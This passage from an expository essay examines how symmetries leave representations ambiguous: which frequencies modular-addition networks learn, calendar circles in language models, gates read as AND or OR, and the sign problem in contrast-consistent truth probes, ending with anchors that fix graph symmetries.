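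Renaming also turns one frequency into another. On the circle of frequency 1, the numbers run in order from 0 to 6. Multiplying each number by 3 modulo 7 renames these points 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, which is the order on the circle of frequency 5.

| Frequency | Order round the circle | Same circle in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | frequency 6 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | frequency 5 |
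| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | frequency 4 |

Multiplying by −1 sends a to −a (6 to 1 modulo 7, for example). Since cos(−x) = cos(x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x), this keeps every cosine and flips the sign of every sine, so the points stay on the same circle but run in the opposite direction. Frequencies k and p − k therefore describe one circle in two directions, and choosing between them is like choosing between the complex numbers i and −i. For p = 113, the 112 nonzero frequencies form 56 circles.

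### How many renamings preserve the addition table?

What the circles represent depends on which labels have to agree. Suppose A renames the first number, B renames the second and C renames their sum. These renamings preserve the addition table if C(a + b) = A(a) + B(b) for every a and b.

Setting b = 0 gives A(a) = C(a) − B(0), and setting a = 0 gives B(b) = C(b) − A(0). Putting these back into the original equation, and using A(0) + B(0) = C(0), gives C(a + b) = C(a) + C(b) − C(0). Let D(x) be C(x) − C(0). Then D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b), so D(2) is twice D(1), D(3) is three times D(1), and in general D(x) = ux, where u is D(1). This u can't be zero, or every answer would get the same name. All the possible renamings therefore have the form

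A(a) = ua + s, B(b) = ub + t, C(c) = uc + s + t.

For p = 113, there are 112 choices for the multiplier u and 113 each for the shifts s and t.

| Labels | Condition | Renamings |
|---|---|---|
| separate for a, b and the answer | none | 112 × 113 × 113 = 1,430,128 |
| shared by a and b | s = t | 112 × 113 = 12,656 |
| shared by all three | s = t = 0 | 112 |

Real networks also differ in how many renamings apply. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with separate weights for each input and for the output, so all 1,430,128 renamings apply. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses one embedding for both inputs but has separate output weights, which leaves 12,656. If a network used the same weights for inputs and outputs, 112 would remain. These are the automorphisms of addition in the strict sense, and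 only the identity also preserves multiplication.

Shifting the labels rotates a circle without changing its frequency. If the inputs and the answer have separate labels, even zero is no longer special, because shifting the labels of a by s and those of b by t can be offset by shifting the labels of the answer, C, by s + t. Trained networks show the same freedom. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a neuron comes to specialise in one frequency, the starting angle of its wave for a plus the starting angle for b approaches the starting angle for the answer. The two input angles can be anything as long as the output angle is their sum.

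A few known labels remove all this freedom. If all three sets of labels agree, the label of one nonzero number fixes u and hence every other label. If only the inputs share labels, two labels fix u and s. If all three sets are separate, removing the freedom takes two labels for the first input and one for the second.

### Is every frequency equally likely?

A learner is indifferent to labels if renaming the numbers in its data only renames what it learns. A network with one-hot inputs and independent random starting weights has this property, because training treats the weights for 3 exactly like those for 4.

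Suppose such a network learns frequency k. Now multiply every label by u and let each number's weights move with it. The new network still adds correctly, but its circle has frequency k/u, meaning the number whose product with u is k. The renamed starting weights and training pairs were exactly as likely as the original ones, so a network is as likely to learn k/u as k. If p is prime, some u turns k into any other nonzero frequency. An indifferent learner should therefore find all of them equally likely. (Frequency 0 puts every number at the same point, so it can't help with addition.)

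If a network mod 113 ends up with five circles, each of the 56 frequencies has a 5 in 56 chance of appearing, or about 9%. This is an average over starting weights and training pairs, and a particular choice of training pairs could favour some frequencies. The frequencies also don't have to appear independently of each other, so 1 and 2 could appear together unusually often, provided the same is true of k and 2k for every k.

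One run can't test the prediction, even though its frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) look random. Multiplying every input by 14 changes these frequencies to 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, if opposite frequencies count as the same, and that set must be exactly as likely.

Theory and larger samples support this. He et al. prove that in a two-layer network that squares its inputs, almost every random start leads each neuron to a single frequency and its opposite. For addition, all nonzero frequencies are equally likely, and so are all starting angles. In their experiment, each pair of opposite frequencies turned up about equally often. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network in which each of 512 neurons specialises in one frequency, and together they cover all 11 available circles.

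That network used every circle, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network used only five. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes training as a competition in which some circles grow and others die out. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a proof that certain wide networks must use every frequency to separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin. The symmetry argument implies that no circle has an advantage because of its frequency, but it doesn't determine how many circles survive.

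The prediction is weaker if p isn't prime. On a 66-hour clock, frequency 33 puts all the even numbers at one point and all the odd numbers at the opposite point. No renaming can turn this into frequency 1, which gives each number its own point, so the two needn't be equally common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) counted frequencies over 500 runs of each architecture. When networks trained on addition mod 66 learned frequency 22 or 33, they used far fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies.

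A different input format can also favour some frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) shows that networks starting from very small weights learn frequencies in order of their strength in the number encoding, strongest first. A one-hot vector contains every nonzero frequency equally. If the encoding instead made frequency 3 strongest, learning would depend on how the numbers were labelled.

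### What picks the winner?

Although the task treats all frequencies alike, most neurons end up with just one. Wang and colleagues trace this to the data. For a fixed a, the right answer is always b shifted by a, and shifting a wave changes its starting angle but not its frequency. The frequencies within a neuron therefore grow almost independently while the weights are small. The frequency whose random starting weights are largest and best aligned soon dominates. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, eliminates neurons that start too weak.

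Random starting weights therefore determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches, like the coin toss in the earlier example of a ball between two equally deep valleys. Training can't settle on one solution from an exactly symmetric start, and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that it can also fail to do so from a start that isn't exactly symmetric.

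Memana considers a single neuron that is active only when the sum of its inputs is positive. Its starting weights are the same for every number except 0, and only 0 + 0 activates it. Multiplying the labels by any u leaves this state unchanged, so by Curie's principle training can't favour a frequency. The neuron soon stops responding to anything, with its weights spread equally over all (p − 1)/2 circles. Random weights would almost never be perfectly symmetric, but Memana proves that all sufficiently similar starts can also end without settling on a single frequency, which happens with a probability above zero.

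The counterexample doesn't contradict He and colleagues' theorem, which is about neurons that square their inputs. It also does little to weaken the account of whole networks, since a single neuron can't learn the addition table. But it shows that learning modular addition doesn't force every neuron to settle on one frequency.

### What does a circle represent on its own?

Given the 113 embeddings without their labels, and the layers that combine them, you could tell that the embeddings form a cycle and that combining two of them gives a third. But you couldn't tell which one represents 1, because each of the renamings counted above gives another perfect match.

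The distances between embeddings depend on which frequencies the network happened to learn, so a theory that inferred similarities between numbers from them would get the content wrong. If the five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network were the same size, for example, each number's nearest neighbours would be the two numbers 16 places away, although nothing about addition mod 113 makes 16 special. The network produces right answers by adding angles, so the addition of angles is a much better candidate for the relation that matters.

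The label-free method that Kawakita and colleagues used for colour could pair different numbers here. Suppose a second network learned frequencies 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, again with circles of equal size. Its distances would match those of the first network perfectly, but the best plan would pair 1 in the first network with 14 or 99 in the second. A perfect match between two vehicles therefore doesn't show that they represent the same number.

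A circle doesn't even show that the network is adding. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that under multiplication mod 113, the nonzero numbers form a cycle of 112. Mod 7, they form a cycle of six, because the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. In this cycle, 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps from 1, so their product is five steps from 1, at 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by adding angles on a six-point circle, and the circle alone would look the same as one for addition mod 6.

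The embeddings connect each input position to a point on the circle, and the output weights connect each point to an output position. These connections are ordinary anchors, which the circle itself lacks. If the input position for 5 leads to a certain point, that point represents whatever the input position stands for, and its content is as definite as the input's.

But the same question then arises for the inputs. The researchers assigned the number 5 to the network's sixth input position when they prepared the data, and nothing inside the network connects the two. If they had multiplied all their labels by 3, the network would still add perfectly with the same weights, but the activity they now label 5 would be labeled 15. So the whole network, including its input and output weights, determines how its positions combine, while the researchers' labels determine which numbers those positions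 stand for.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models also learn circles, but from text in which the words already have uses. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models place the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They tested the models with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

Circles for the months usually follow calendar order, unlike the circles for addition mod 113. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains this by how often words appear near each other. It proves that if the strength of the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, simple word-embedding models must arrange the months by sines and cosines. Nearby months appear together more often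 than distant ones, so the lowest frequency, frequency 1, is the strongest. In a table of sums mod p, by contrast, all the frequencies are equivalent when p is prime.

The symmetries of a calendar depend on which relation counts:

| Relation | Symmetries of 7 weekdays | Symmetries of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| addition, with the first day or month as 0 | 6 | 4 |
| "comes right after" | 7 | 12 |
| distance round the cycle | 14 | 24 |

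Twelve isn't prime, so only multiplication by 1, 5, 7 or 11 relabels the numbers one-to-one while preserving addition mod 12. Doubling, for example, would give 0 and 6 the same label. Any rotation of the months preserves the relation "comes right after". Rotations and reflections both preserve distance, so distance doesn't determine whether the year runs forwards or backwards. Counts of which words appear near each other don't determine the direction either, because January appears near February exactly as often as February appears near January. A language model can learn the direction from other evidence, such as word order.

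Music has a similar circle at a different frequency. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) studied which chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. The chords formed the circle of fifths, in which neighbours are seven semitones apart. Multiplying the semitone order by 7 mod 12 gives this order. Addition mod 12 works the same way in both orders, so the preference for fifths comes from Bach's habits.

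Bach's chords also have an approximate mirror symmetry that exchanges major and minor. A model that assumed only that transposing all the chords makes no difference captured 83% of the variation in how strongly chords go together. Assuming that exchanging major and minor also makes no difference reduced this only to 82%. It would therefore be hard to work out which chords are major from these statistics alone.

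### Does ordinary usage break the symmetry?

Real text is only approximately symmetric. Storan and colleagues measured how closely pairs of months are associated in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average association at each distance around the year predicted the associations of individual pairs well but not perfectly (R² = 0.87). The median step on the main circle was 31 degrees, close to the expected 30.

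Some irregularities in the circles reflect facts about words rather than time. "May" is also a verb, so Storan and colleagues had to separate the two uses. Karkada and colleagues found that a language model's circle of months becomes more regular in its later layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

Months also differ in how often they appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months appear together from their Wikipedia statistics, the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

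Seasonal words can show that December is a winter month only if something distinguishes winter from summer. If every seasonal word moved round the year along with the months, the relations among them would stay the same. Half of this change occurs in the southern hemisphere, where people ski in July because the months keep the same order but are linked to different weather.

The days of the week are unevenly spaced too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44.33 to 59.81 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Even spacing would make every gap about 51.4 degrees. Because seven is prime, a nontrivial rotation could preserve the gaps only if they were all equal, so none of the six nontrivial rotations is an exact symmetry of this circle.

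Differences of a few degrees in the gaps between patterns seem unlikely to explain why one pattern represents Tuesday rather than Friday, since retraining the model might change the gaps without changing what it uses each pattern for. The connections between each pattern and the word "Tuesday" are a more plausible explanation, and they would explain it equally well if the circle were perfectly regular.

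### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle through the seven points for the days of the week also contains the points between them, which might represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" and "late evening" shift a day's position towards a neighbouring day.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama but doubt that they represent time. Naming a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state halfway from one day to the next, its prediction of the hour a train would leave changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle, linked to "early" and "late", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

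Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence made it less clear whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the model's state mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of their evidence is that small changes near a day affect later layers less than changes between days, but they acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand what causes such patterns. The train experiment is more convincing because it tests whether the model uses the position to predict the time. If they are right, the structure to match is a cycle of seven days rather than a continuous circle, which has infinitely many rotations.

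### Does a language model add by turning the circle?

A model can have a circle without using it for calculation. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has circles for weekdays and months but can't answer the calendar questions. Llama-3.1-8B usually can, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it uses another method.

To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state for six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

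The calculation still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. Only 28 neurons in one layer do most of the adding, and the model uses the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A circle for the answer month appears several layers later, after the model has computed the sum. The circle of months therefore seems to help store the question and express the answer without doing the addition.

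This method requires choosing a month to count from, which the question leaves open. August is 8 only if January is 1, but a model that started counting at March would get the same answers to every question about how many months later something happens. A regular circle of months has no first month, but Llama's numbers start at January because people number the months that way.

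## Can true be told from false by logical consistency alone?

Logic has only two truth values, so the only way to rename them is to swap them. If negation is the only relation between them, the swap changes nothing, because "not" still takes each value to the other. Suppose someone sorts a thousand statements into two piles and always puts a statement and its negation in different piles. You could check that the sorting is consistent, but you couldn't tell from that which pile contains the true statements.

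"And" breaks this symmetry. "X and Y" is true only when both parts are true. Exchanging true and false throughout turns this rule into the rule for "or", which makes a compound false only when both parts are false. The swap is therefore an automorphism of the truth values with "not" alone, but it is no longer one when "and" is added. Logicians call "and" and "or" duals because the swap turns each into the other.

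Some functions are their own duals, so adding them doesn't help tell true from false. Majority vote among three statements is an example, because reversing all three truth values reverses the result. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, point out that any circuit with only self-dual parts computes a self-dual function. Such a circuit, whatever its size, computes the same function when true and false are exchanged.

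Even "and" helps tell true from false only if its meaning is fixed. If "and" can be reinterpreted as "or", swapping true and false again preserves the logical structure, just as reversing an ordered line preserves its structure if "comes before" can be reinterpreted as "comes after".

### One gate, two functions

Fresco and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a similar example in about 1950.

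| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means true, this is an AND gate. If low means true, it is an OR gate.

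The two voltages play different roles in the gate. Whenever the inputs differ, the output is low, so "the output when the inputs differ" describes low and not high. But the gate's structure doesn't determine whether low means false, which makes it an AND gate, or true, which makes it an OR gate.

Relabelling can turn the gate into only some logical functions. If all three wires use the same code, the only options are AND and OR. If each wire can have its own code, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Separate labels for inputs and answers allowed more renamings of a clock in the same way. Each reading gives a different function, but in every one, three rows of the truth table have the same output and the fourth differs. None is "exclusive or", which is true in two rows and false in two.

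### What does the gate compute?

The philosophers Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak argue that structure alone can't determine which logical function a gate computes, so the voltages must also represent something. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) agrees that structure doesn't determine whether a gate computes AND or OR, but denies that a theory of computation needs to. On his view, the gate's pattern of voltages determines what it computes, and that pattern is neutral between AND and OR.

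Dewhurst compares the gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Either gate could serve as an AND gate on its own. But an engineer could easily tell them apart if both were in the same system, much as anyone can tell a left glove from a right one without knowing which is called "left".

Fresco and colleagues object to this answer because, if the exact voltages matter, a gate that works between 0 and 10 volts doesn't compute the same function as one that works between 50 and 100 volts, and neither matches a gate that runs on water pressure. Dewhurst admits that his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and suggests letting experts decide which physical differences matter. But if they ignore the difference between high and low voltage and keep only the fact that one state overrides the other, the gate and its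 mirror image count as the same gate.

Fiona Doherty takes this point further by arguing that if only structure matters, and swapping 0 and 1 preserves structure, then 0 and 1 seem to be the same digit, which is absurd. Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, reply that two things can share all their structural properties and still be two, like Black's spheres. Many real circuits may not need this reply. The swap preserves the structure of two digits related only by negation, but not that of a circuit whose output is always the same digit when its inputs differ.

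Shagrir's best case for content involves a robot arm with two touch sensors. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he considers a gate whose output is high unless both inputs are low, and connects it in two ways:

- If the sensors send a high voltage when something touches them, and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves when something touches either sensor. "Or" explains the movement.
- If the sensors send a low voltage when something touches them, and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when something touches both. "And" explains the movement.

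The gate is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something outside it. Shagrir thinks it comes from what the voltages represent. Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is purely causal. She argues that we can completely explain the movement by how touching a sensor affects the voltage and how the voltage affects the arm.

Egan seems right about the movement. But even the complete wiring doesn't settle whether to use "and" or "or". In the first arrangement, the arm moves if something touches the left sensor or the right one. It stays still if nothing touches the left sensor and nothing touches the right one. Both sentences fully describe the same behaviour, the first with "or" and the second with "and". Which one belongs in an explanation depends on whether we need to explain why the arm moves or why it stays still.

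This also limits what we can conclude about observers from the gate. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses it to argue that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) objects that labelling a voltage doesn't make a gate switch. Both are partly right, because an observer can choose between "and" and "or" but can't make the gate compute "exclusive or". Curtis-Trudel takes a similar middle position, arguing that a physical system has a unique computational identity once the labelling is fixed.

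Fresco and colleagues accept that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. But they think a neuroscientist who finds such a gate in a brain should look further, because "it computes either AND or OR" is true but not very informative, and the neighbouring cells may show which description explains the animal's behaviour. They also speculate that brains save resources by using one structure for both functions.

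In another of Shagrir's examples, which is easy to confuse with this one, a gate distinguishes low, medium and high voltages. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. It is an OR gate if medium counts as high and an AND gate if medium counts as low, with high meaning true in both cases. This ambiguity comes from grouping the voltages differently, not from swapping true and false, so it has nothing to do with symmetry.

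### Searching for truth without labels

A method for finding what a language model treats as true, even when its output is false, is open to the same swap. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted a method that might eventually work on questions people can't answer, so they couldn't rely on people to supply correct answers. Instead, they used the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

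Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Take a yes–no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and write one version with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its hidden state for each, which is a long list of numbers from inside the network.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise, the method could simply detect which word comes last.
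4. Train a probe, which is a small classifier, to turn each hidden state into a probability that the version is true.

The probe multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights θ, adds a number b, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If p is the probability for the "Yes" version and q the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

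(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when p and q add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting ½, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only if at least one of p and q is zero.

Reversing the signs of θ and b replaces p by 1 − p and q by 1 − q. The first squared quantity changes from p + q − 1 to 1 − p − q, which has the same square. In the second term, the smaller of 1 − p and 1 − q is 1 minus the larger of p and q. If p and q add up to 1, that equals the smaller of p and q, so this term doesn't change either.

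| | p | q | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| After the replacement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Doesn't add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| After the replacement | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last two rows differ only because the confidence term is lower when both probabilities are low. The loss still can't be used to tell which answers are true. The probe answers "Yes" when the average of p and 1 − q is above ½, so exchanging p and q reverses its answer, but the exchange leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, whatever p and q add up to.

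### Choosing the sign

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not determine which of the probe's two labels means "true". In their evaluation, they used the correct answers to choose the more accurate labelling for each test set. With this choice, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, excluding a sixth model that had been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

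Choosing the better labelling inflates the score only slightly by luck. On 400 questions, random guesses would score about 52% on average. But it hides reversals, because a probe that was right only 29% of the time would score 71%.

A few easy questions with known answers would be enough to choose the sign, as long as the sign stays the same on harder questions. If a probe separates true from false correctly 71% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 such questions would give the right sign about 96% of the time. This would be a small departure from using no labels.

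Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which pile is false without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements in different piles, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one. The pile that contains the "and" statement is the false pile.

Counting how often conjunctions are true would also work. If two independent statements are each true half the time, their conjunction is true a quarter of the time. With the labels reversed, it would seem to be true three quarters of the time. A probe that is right on 71% of conjunctions, whether they are true or false, would label about 40% of them true with the correct sign and 60% with the wrong one, so a few hundred examples would be enough to identify the correct sign. Questions with many possible answers would also help.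 At most one of twenty cities is the capital of France, so the larger group of answers should be the false ones.

These methods assume that the model works out the truth of compound statements, that the probe can read the result, and that "and" means *and*. A researcher who couldn't tell whether a model's word for joining statements meant "and" or "or" would face the same two readings as with the gate. Researchers know English, so they can use their knowledge of the word to choose between the readings.

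### What if the direction isn't about truth?

A probe can also fail because it has found something other than truth, and reversing the sign won't fix that. Suppose it gives p = 1 and q = 0 for every question about animals, and p = 0 and q = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss are zero, as they would be for any other way of assigning 1 to one answer and 0 to the other. Three questions allow eight such patterns, and 600 questions allow 2⁶⁰⁰, of which only one is entirely right and one entirely reversed. A linear probe can't produce every pattern once there are enough questions, but the consistency condition doesn't distinguish among those it can produce.

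Adding more logical constraints wouldn't be enough to tell true from false. "And" and "or" rule out the reversed labelling because they determine which compound sentences are true given the answers to the basic questions, but they don't determine those answers. A coherent fantasy novel obeys all the laws of logic, and so do the opinions of a careful person with false beliefs. A probe that tracked what a typical internet user would say could therefore pass every consistency test that the user's opinions pass.

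When CCS finds truth, it must do so partly because truth is prominent in the hidden states. Burns and colleagues' results with a simpler method support this. They took the difference between the hidden states for each pair of answers and found the direction in which these differences varied most. This method doesn't use the consistency loss, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than CCS. Most of the success seems to come from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that once CCS has removed the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

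There is some evidence that CCS found more than a quirk of each dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews, where the question was whether a review was positive, averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. This is weaker evidence if the researchers again chose the better labelling for each test set, because a direction that pointed towards "true" in one dataset and "false" in another would still seem to transfer.

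Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers had hoped to show that the model still represented the truth internally while imitating falsehoods. But starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt format may have caused the drop.

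### Later work on truth probes

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a truth direction can arise. They trained a very small transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. This pattern in the text has the same mirror symmetry as negation, because it would still hold if true and false were swapped. It can explain why a model would sort statements into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group contains the true statements.

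The sign can also differ between kinds of statement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. This could happen if a probe tracked whether a sentence would be true without the word "not". It would classify "Paris is in France" correctly and "Paris is not in France" incorrectly. Bürger and colleagues found that two dimensions are enough to represent truth across both kinds of statement, with one direction for whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

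*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also finds that a single direction captures less of the available information in models that have learned fewer of the facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a truth direction. It finds that when a model does have a distinct one, a simple probe trained on correct answers can locate it and generalises well.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and that they break down when it has to work out intermediate results. This makes conjunctions less promising for finding the sign, because a model has to combine two judgments to evaluate them. Probes on early layers may also pick up superficial features of the text instead of truth. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction,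 and sometimes helps a probe generalise.

The angle between the directions found on two tasks can help show what has gone wrong. If the directions are exactly opposite, the only mistake is in the sign, and reversing one makes them agree. If they are at right angles, reversing one leaves them at right angles, so fixing the sign on one task doesn't help determine it on the other. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles and uses this to explain why probes trained on one task fail on another.

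## Can more structure or outside contact remove the ambiguity?

The remedy for the ambiguity depends on how far the symmetry extends. Adding "and" to "not" is enough to tell true from false, as long as the meaning of "and" is fixed. On the map of the mirror-image town, one printed street name distinguishes east from west. But if the whole universe were its own mirror image, no further relation or label would distinguish left from right.

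| What is symmetric | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| only the part under examination | truth values with "not" alone | examine more of the structure |
| the whole represented domain, but not the rest of the world | addition mod 7 | connect some vehicles to their targets from outside |
| the whole world, including the system | Simon in a symmetric universe | none |

More structure can remove the ambiguity in some domains but not in others, so it is easy to choose the wrong remedy. The hue circle looks symmetric, but lightness and the uneven number of distinguishable hues probably remove the symmetry without any labels. No amount of studying the addition table mod 7 will show which element is 1.

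### Adding a relation

Every automorphism of addition mod p multiplies all the numbers by some nonzero u. If it must also preserve multiplication, then u × u = u, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 goes to u. If p is prime, we can divide both sides by u, so u = 1. Every number therefore stays where it is, and the domain is rigid.

Multiplying every number by 3 mod 7, for example, preserves sums but not products. The true equation 2 × 4 = 1 becomes 6 × 5 = 3, which is false because 30 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7.

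Multiplication makes the domain rigid because it distinguishes 1 as the only nonzero number that equals its own square. The other numbers can then be described in terms of 1, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on.

Adding a relation such as multiplication to the domain helps to fix what a network represents only if the network's vehicles have a matching relation. A network trained only to add does not need a process that combines two embeddings into the embedding of their product. If a network used the same embeddings to add and to multiply, only one assignment of numbers to embeddings would fit both operations.

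### When the larger domain is symmetric too

Adding elements is less reliable than adding relations. Suppose the map of the mirror-image town shows a church on the western side and none on the eastern side, so that the map now fits the town in only one way. If a wider map shows an identical church at the mirror-image spot, which the first map left out, the ambiguity returns.

More generally, enlarging a domain removes the ambiguity between two elements only if no automorphism of the larger domain carries one to the other.

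This can go wrong with directions in space. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that language models represent positions using three basic directions at right angles to each other, for "left", "above" and "in front". Opposites such as "left" and "right" point in opposite directions.

Left and right alone have two symmetries, the identity and the swap. Adding the other two axes increases this to 48, because there are six ways to rearrange the three axes and each axis can then keep or reverse its direction. Even if something outside the structure fixes "above" and "in front", swapping left and right still preserves every right angle and every pair of opposites. The distant correspondent had the same difficulty after agreeing on "up" and "forward".

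Large domains are often rigid, though. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs. *Fixing Numbers of Graphs and Groups* (Gibbons and Laison, 2009) cites a proof that almost all graphs are rigid. This gives some reason to expect no exact symmetry in something as irregular as everything people say about colour, but much less reason to expect none in space or arithmetic, whose relations follow simple rules, unlike those of a random graph.

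### How many anchors are enough?

Gibbons and Laison define the fixing number of a graph as the size of the smallest set of points for which the identity is the only automorphism that moves none of them. This is also the number of anchors needed. If two matchings agree on every anchor, the automorphism that turns one into the other moves none of the anchors, so it must be the identity and the two matchings are the same.

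Anchoring an element divides the number of matchings by the size of that element's orbit. In addition mod 7, the nonzero numbers form an orbit of six, so anchoring any one of them reduces six matchings to one. After each anchor, the orbits must be recomputed using only the remaining symmetries.

| Domain | Matchings | After one anchor | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 7 | 6 | 1 | | |
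| Three interchangeable colour channels | 6 | 2 | 1 | |
| Twelve hours, with distance only | 24 | 2 | 1 | |
| Three axes, with opposites | 48 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The table assumes well-chosen anchors. Anchoring 0 in addition mod 7 doesn't reduce the ambiguity, because every automorphism already leaves 0 in place. On the circle of hours, anchoring 12 leaves one reflection. That reflection also keeps 6 in place, so any remaining hour except 6 works as a second anchor. For a cycle of any length, any two points that aren't directly opposite are enough (Albertson and Boutin, 2007, *Using Determining Sets to Distinguish Kneser Graphs*). Each remaining point then has a unique relation to the anchors. With 12 and 3 anchored, for example, 4 is the only hour four steps from 12 and one step from 3.

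If the modulus isn't prime, anchoring one nonzero number may not be enough for addition either. The automorphisms of addition mod 12 are multiplication by 1, 5, 7 and 11. Anchoring 1 leaves only the identity, but anchoring 2 also leaves multiplication by 7, since 2 × 7 = 14, which is 2 mod 12. Anchoring 6 leaves all four automorphisms, because each of them maps 6 to itself.

Two domains with equally many symmetries can need different numbers of anchors. In one of Gibbons and Laison's examples, a hexagon has 12 symmetries and needs two anchors. A triangle with a separate pair of joined points also has 12, but it needs three anchors, two for the triangle and one for the pair. An anchor that rules out any matchings rules out at least half of those remaining, so twelve matchings never require more than three anchors.

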